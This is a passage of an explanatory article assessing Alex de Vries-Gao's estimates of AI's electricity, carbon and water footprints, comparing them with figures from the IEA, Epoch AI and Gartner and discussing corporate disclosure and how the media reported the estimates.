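Total electricity use has grown faster than the headlines of 2023 suggested. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. AI-focused data centres actually used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA figures in Our World in Data. Taking out cooling, which de Vries suggested adds 10 to 50 per cent to the servers' use, leaves roughly 103 to 141 terawatt-hours, so AI had reached his 2027 range two years early. Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* had already concluded that AI was on course to exceed his prediction. The prediction was too low as a forecast of AI's total use. Whether it was right about the electricity one year's Nvidia servers would use won't be clear until the company's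 2027 shipments are known.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

De Vries accepted that AI was becoming more efficient. Google's GLaM model, which came 18 months after GPT-3, had seven times as many parameters but took 2.8 times less energy to train. But he expected a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper to use, so people use it more and cancel some or all of the saving. In the extreme case, known as Jevons' paradox after an argument from 1865, total use ends up higher than before. He suggested that the AI boom of 2022 and 2023 might be an example. Efficient models could also bring old graphics chips back into use, such as those once used to mine Ethereum, and developers might use any energy saved to pursue small gains in accuracy that had previously required too much energy.

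The opposing view appears in Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (2024). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that similar forecasts had been badly wrong before. In 2019 a French think tank equated half an hour of Netflix with driving 6.4 kilometres, when the correct figure was under 100 metres. Castro expected developers to find smaller models that worked as well and to store answers to common questions. The best evidence for this view is a study by Eric Masanet and colleagues, who found that computing work in data centres grew more than fivefold between 2010 and 2018 while electricity use rose by 6 per cent. Koomey, who had criticised the Bitcoin index, compared the enthusiasm for AI to the dot-com boom and doubted that AI would take over the whole economy.

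De Vries cited the 6 per cent figure himself but argued that AI would grow too fast for the pattern to continue. "With AI, the whole principle is that bigger is better," he told Physics Today. Roberto Verdecchia of the University of Florence agreed, saying that developers were releasing models too quickly to spend time on efficiency.

Energy per prompt has fallen sharply, as Castro expected, but data centres' electricity use rose from about 270 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 485 in 2025, according to the IEA series in Our World in Data. So far, this supports the claim in de Vries's article that efficiency would probably not offset all the growth. It does not establish Jevons' paradox, because demand might have grown anyway as the models became more useful, and without the efficiency gains the total could be higher still. De Vries went further in the interview with Scientific American, saying that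 "boosting efficiency is not really saving energy in the end", but the evidence does not support that as a general rule.

### His advice

De Vries did not expect efficiency to solve the problem, so he advised developers to ask whether a task needed AI at all. He wrote that some applications would not benefit from it, and that in others the drawbacks might outweigh the benefits. "If AI is part of that solution, okay, go ahead," he told Scientific American, but he said developers should otherwise leave it out. He also wanted people who discussed AI's errors and biases to count sustainability among its risks.

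He also suggested that regulators consider requiring companies to disclose AI's environmental impact. He wanted to know where the servers were and what generated their electricity, because he cared most about carbon emissions. According to VU Amsterdam, the European Union's AI Act now requires companies to report energy use, but only for training, which accounts for the smaller part. Google published its figures for Gemini voluntarily. He criticized its claim that a prompt uses about five drops of water. In Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use*, he called that figure the "tip of the iceberg" because it omits the water that power stations use. The median per prompt is also not enough to calculate a company's total electricity use, which requires the number of prompts and their average consumption.

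## How did he estimate AI's electricity, carbon and water use in 2025?

When de Vries-Gao studied AI's electricity use again in 2025, companies were publishing even less about it than in 2023. Google had been the only large technology company to report AI's share of its energy use, but it had stopped doing so and now called the distinction between AI and other computing "not meaningful". Google and Microsoft both said AI was increasing their consumption, but at best they gave one total for all their data centres.

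In *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Joule*, De Vries-Gao (2025) estimated how many AI chips the industry had made and how much electricity they would need. Chip makers keep their customers' orders confidential, so he used analysts' estimates as "a last resort". The commentary describes him as a PhD candidate and lists the Dutch central bank among his affiliations, so he still had both roles that year.

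### From wafers to gigawatts

Processor speeds have grown much faster than memory speeds, so memory now limits how fast AI accelerators can work. TSMC's CoWoS packaging speeds up the exchange of data between the two. Nvidia, AMD and Google all relied on it, and TSMC told investors in both 2023 and 2024 that it could not meet demand. TSMC's CoWoS capacity therefore limited how many advanced accelerators these companies could make. De Vries-Gao had used TSMC's wafers in a similar way in 2018 to check how many Bitcoin machines Bitmain could build.

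In the main version of CoWoS, the processor and memory sit on a piece of silicon called an interposer, which TSMC cuts from a round wafer 300 millimetres across. The larger the interposer, the fewer accelerators one wafer can supply. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. They estimated that Nvidia used 44 per cent of it in 2023 and 48 per cent in 2024, while AMD used 8 per cent and then 10 per cent.

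| Accelerator series | Wafers | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators made | Rated power each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 0.77 million | 400 W | 0.31 GW |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 0.80 million | 700 W | 0.56 GW |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3.34 million | 700 W | 2.34 GW |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 0.30 million | 700 W | 0.21 GW |
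| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 0.17 million | 500 W | 0.08 GW |
| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 0.39 million | 750 W | 0.29 GW |

The total is 3.8 gigawatts. It covers only two companies' accelerators, without the servers around them, and assumes that all of them run at full power. De Vries-Gao adjusted it in three steps:

- 3.8 GW ÷ 0.57 = 6.7 GW, because Nvidia and AMD used only 57 per cent of the wafers over the two years
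- 6.7 GW × 1.79 = 12.0 GW, because a complete AI system has a rated power at least 79 per cent higher than its accelerators alone
- 12.0 GW × 0.65 × 1.2 = 9.4 GW, for a utilisation rate of 65 per cent and a PUE of 1.2

Without the other makers' chips, the same steps give 5.3 gigawatts. His range for hardware made in 2023 and 2024 was therefore 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts, or 46 to 82 terawatt-hours over a full year. That is 11 to 20 per cent of the 415 terawatt-hours that the IEA estimated for all data centres in 2024.

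TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity again in 2025. By de Vries-Gao's figures, hardware made in 2024 accounts for about 6.8 of the 9.4 gigawatts. Twice as much new hardware in 2025 would add about 13.7, for a total of 23 gigawatts by the end of the year. He noted that this would exceed Bitcoin mining's demand and approach half of the 47.4 gigawatts that all data centres used on average in 2024. The share is closer to 42 per cent if AI's demand at the end of 2025 is compared with the IEA's later total for that year, which averages about 55 gigawatts. He also warned that poor yields from a new version of CoWoS, export controls or a shortage of power for data centres could slow the growth.

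### How sound is the 23 gigawatts?

The wafer counts come from analysts whose models are private. De Vries-Gao checked them against TSMC's statement that capacity had more than doubled in 2024, which supports the growth rate but not the absolute numbers. Some of his other choices were cautious. For example, he assumed seven Blackwell accelerators per wafer, while Morgan Stanley analysts expected 14. His PUE of 1.2 is well below the world average of 1.56 that he quotes, and multiplying by the utilisation rate assumes that idle hardware uses no electricity. He tested utilisation rates of 55 to 75 per cent and PUEs of 1.1 to 1.3. Together, these ranges would put his estimate of 9.4 gigawatts between 7.3 and 11.7.

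The scaling for other chipmakers is harder to defend because it adds 2.9 gigawatts for chips whose size and power use he did not know, mainly those Google designs for itself with Broadcom. He assumed these chips draw as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's. In *Joule* he gave the results with and without this step. By December, when he calculated AI's carbon and water footprints, he had dropped the 5.3-gigawatt estimate and was using 9.4 gigawatts, previously the top of his range, as the bottom.

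Epoch AI's estimate provides a check on de Vries-Gao's because it counts chip sales instead of wafers. Epoch AI estimated 30 gigawatts, assuming that every chip runs at full power. At the 65 per cent of full power that de Vries-Gao assumed, that would be 19.5 gigawatts, so his estimate of 23 is almost a fifth higher.

The gap is wider for the chips alone. A Business Today (2026) article on a Stanford report gives 11.8 gigawatts for the chips out of a total of 29.6, which appears to be Epoch AI's estimate. De Vries-Gao's accelerators would need about 16.4 gigawatts at full power. He may have overestimated how many accelerators TSMC's customers made or how much power the undisclosed ones use. The gap is narrower in the totals because Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and everything else, while his factors come to 2.15. Business Today also writes that data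 centres "were using" the 29.6 gigawatts, but Epoch AI describes its figure as what the chips would need at full load.

The IEA's estimate of 155 terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centres is the best comparison for electricity actually used over the year. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Gartner has a lower estimate of about 95 terawatt-hours for AI servers in 2025 and expects 175 in 2026. If Gartner counts only the servers, a PUE of 1.2 would raise its 2025 figure to 114.

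| Estimate for 2025 | What it covers | Electricity | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries-Gao, low | Hardware made in 2023 and 2024 only | 82 TWh | 9.4 GW |
| De Vries-Gao, high | End-of-year level for the whole year | 201 TWh | 23 GW |
| Midpoint of the two | Steady growth during the year | 142 TWh | 16.2 GW |
| IEA, in Our World in Data | AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh | 17.7 GW |
| Gartner, in Tom's Hardware | AI servers | 95 TWh | 10.8 GW |

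Both ends of his range are unrealistic for a full year. The low end assumes that nobody installed new AI hardware in 2025, and the high end assumes that all of the year's new hardware was running on 1 January. The midpoint is within 10 per cent of the IEA's figure, which is encouraging, but the IEA did not measure AI's consumption either. Ritchie explains in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the agency builds its total from server shipments and the servers' power draw, much as de Vries-Gao did. Estimates also depend on what counts as AI. The IEA had attributed 15 per cent of data centres' 2024 electricity to AI, or about 62 terawatt-hours. But its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 103 terawatt-hours for 2024.

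A reader's comment on Masley's blog post *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* criticises the *Joule* commentary more harshly. The commenter writes that de Vries-Gao assumed every chip always runs at maximum power, confused the energy for making chips with the energy for running them, and overstated AI's use in 2025 by a factor of two or three. The first two claims are wrong, since he applied a 65 per cent utilisation rate and left manufacturing out. The third is hard to reconcile with the later estimates, because his high figure is 1.3 times the IEA's and about twice Gartner's, and his midpoint is much closer to both. The commenter has a better point about supply and deployment, since chips need buildings and grid connections before they use any power, and de Vries-Gao's calculation includes no delay between the factory and the data centre.

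AI's electricity use has continued to grow. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts it at tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Gartner's 175 terawatt-hours would be 31 per cent of the electricity used by all data centres in 2026, according to *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI's energy use. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, while consumption by all data centres rises from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours. S&P Global's total for all data centres in 2025, quoted by Our World in Data, is much higher at 788 terawatt-hours, but it includes cryptocurrency mining.

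### Carbon

In the December paper in *Patterns*, de Vries-Gao multiplied his two power figures by the average carbon intensity of data centres' electricity. The IEA had estimated that generating 460 terawatt-hours for data centres in 2024 released 182 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 395.65 grams per kilowatt-hour:

- 9.4 GW for a year = 82.3 TWh, × 395.65 g = 32.6 million tonnes
- 23 GW for a year = 201.5 TWh, × 395.65 g = 79.7 million tonnes

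Power stations generated the 460 terawatt-hours, but data centres used only 415, presumably because some was lost on the way. De Vries-Gao's gigawatt figures also measure consumption, so dividing the emissions by 415 would have been more consistent and raised both results by about a tenth.

He checked the IEA's average against the environmental reports of eight technology companies, whose combined figure was 356 grams. The American companies were at 320 to 350 grams, and the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent were at 640 and 570. The IEA's figure therefore seems plausible for data centres as a whole, but nobody outside the companies knows whether AI runs on cleaner or dirtier electricity than other computing. The local grids at Apple's, Google's and Meta's American sites range from 170 to 460 grams. New AI data centres may be above average because many rely on gas. Ostrovsky reports that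 the share of data centres' energy from non-renewable sources rose from roughly 60 per cent in 2020 to 65 per cent in 2026.

The paper covers only the operation of AI systems, not the manufacture or disposal of the hardware. De Vries-Gao suggested that future research could look at the full life cycle, and in 2026 he published an estimate of the electronic waste from discarded AI servers.

### Water

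Data centres use water directly, for cooling, and indirectly, through the power stations that supply them. The IEA estimated that in 2023 all data centres used 360 terawatt-hours of electricity and consumed 140 billion litres of water directly and 373 billion indirectly. De Vries-Gao found the direct figure plausible but thought the indirect one, which works out to 1.04 litres per kilowatt-hour, was far too low.

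His main evidence came from Meta, the only company he examined that reports indirect water use. Meta's indirect use was 3.62 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2023, the year of the IEA's estimate, and 3.92 in 2024, nearly four times the IEA's average. He then matched the American data centres of Meta, Apple and Google with data on their local grids, which gave an average of 3.40 litres. At that rate, the world's data centres would have indirectly used about 1,225 billion litres in 2023, rather than the IEA's 373 billion. Adding the IEA's figure for direct use brings the total to about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, which gives his range of 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres for AI in 2025.

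He also cites a report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which is stronger evidence than Meta's figures. The report estimates that American data centres alone indirectly consumed 800 billion litres of water in 2023, more than twice the IEA's figure for the whole world. Unless the laboratory and the IEA count water differently, the IEA's figure must be too low.

De Vries-Gao's replacement is much less certain. It applies an average from American sites to the whole world, and more than half of the electricity use behind that average is a guess. Google does not publish electricity use for each site, so he inferred it from the water each site used for cooling. A data centre that needs little cooling water therefore appears to use little electricity. His estimate for Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, is 799 megawatt-hours a year, an average of 91 kilowatts, which would run about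 fourteen of the eight-GPU servers in his 2023 article. He calculated emissions of 7.2 million tonnes for all of Google's American sites, close to the 6.9 million that Google reports for North America, so the errors may partly cancel out.

Local differences are also far larger for water than for carbon. Water use ranges from 0.68 to 11.98 litres per kilowatt-hour across the grids, and nobody can say which end of that range applies to AI without knowing where it runs. Meta's data centre in Prineville, Oregon, used 13 per cent of the electricity of the company's American sites in 2023 but, by his estimate, accounted for 42 per cent of their indirect water use.

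### New York City and bottled water

De Vries-Gao compared his carbon range with New York City's carbon emissions of 52.2 million tonnes in 2023, and his water range with the 446 billion litres of bottled water that people buy worldwide each year. Both numbers fall inside his ranges, and he wrote that AI's footprints "could" be that large. VU Amsterdam also used "could" at the start of its news release.

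Many newspapers and websites were less careful with his estimates. The Irish Examiner's *AI boom has released same amount of CO2 in 2025* attributed the claim to a report, but also wrote that AI's water use "now exceeds" global demand for bottled water, which is true only in the upper part of his range. The headlines of eWeek's *AI Surge in 2025 Generated As Much CO2 As NYC* (2025) and Madhyamam's *AI’s water use now exceeds global bottled water consumption* left out the uncertainty, though Madhyamam's first sentence included "may". Others were more careful. Dodds, in *AI data centers may have created as much pollution as New York*, hedged the headline and gave the range. Milton also hedged, in *AI may be using the power of New York*, but confused the city's carbon emissions with its power use.

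VU Amsterdam's release quotes De Vries-Gao as saying that AI systems "use", rather than "could use", between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres of water. He was more cautious in an article carried by the site techyes, where he said, "There's no way to put an extremely accurate number on this".

The comparison with New York City's carbon emissions remains reasonable with the IEA's figure of 155 terawatt-hours, which would mean about 61 million tonnes at his carbon intensity. The water comparison depends on whether his or the IEA's figure for indirect water use is right. The same electricity would take about 590 billion litres of water by his factors but only about 220 billion by the IEA's, which is half the world's bottled water.

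Bottled water is also a poor comparison because it suggests that AI competes for drinking water, when power stations consume about 90 per cent of the water in his estimate. It also makes the total sound larger than it is. Masley puts the average American's water footprint at 1,600 litres a day, including food and energy. By that measure, de Vries-Gao's range equals the footprint of roughly 0.5 to 1.3 million Americans.

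### The case for disclosure

Most of these uncertainties exist because companies don't publish the data. De Vries-Gao checked what eleven technology companies disclose, and none reported AI separately from the rest of its computing. Amazon reported the highest emissions from purchased electricity but not how much electricity it used, and ByteDance and the cloud company CoreWeave published no environmental reports at all. He wants governments to require companies to disclose where they run AI systems and on what scale, as well as the PUE and the equivalent measure for cooling water at each site.

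He considers the EU's AI Act too weak for this, because it leaves most environmental reporting voluntary and its one energy requirement covers only training. When members of the European Parliament objected, the European Commission replied only that it would evaluate the Act within two years of its application.

Researchers who disagree with him about numbers share this demand. In a 2024 article that de Vries-Gao cites, Masanet and Koomey, the latter a critic of the Bitcoin index, called for a "data revolution" on AI's energy use. The IEA also wants "more systematic" disclosure. Ritchie shows how little is known about where the electricity goes. Ten billion chatbot queries a day, at a high estimate of one watt-hour each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 per cent of the IEA's total for AI-focused data centres. Training, video generation and AI built into search engines and advertising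 may explain the rest, but companies do not publish a breakdown.

De Vries-Gao and Google disagree about whether Google's estimate of five drops of water (0.26 millilitres) per Gemini prompt should include the water used to generate electricity. Google said it left this out because it "does not fully control the water consumption in electricity generation". De Vries-Gao replied that this water use is a direct consequence of Google's demand for electricity. He also pointed out that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate carbon accounting, requires companies to report the emissions from electricity they buy, although they do not control the power stations either. According to Neowin, he and Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use, also objected that Google lowers its carbon figure by counting the renewable energy it has bought, instead of basing the figure on the grids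 its data centres use.

Masley thinks the criticism of Google's water figure misled readers, because Google had stated clearly what it measured and the article making the criticism never gave the full amount. Using the Berkeley figure for indirect water, he calculated a total of 1.62 millilitres per prompt, or about 32 drops instead of five. He had rounded the electricity per prompt up to 0.3 watt-hours, and Google's own figure of 0.24 gives 1.34 millilitres. Google's water figure therefore leaves out about four-fifths of the total, which supports de Vries-Gao's objection, but the full amount is still tiny for one prompt. De Vries-Gao's concern was the company's total, which he called "actually really bad". He estimated that generating electricity for Google's American data centres consumed 57.5 billion litres of water in 2023, about three times what the sites used for cooling.
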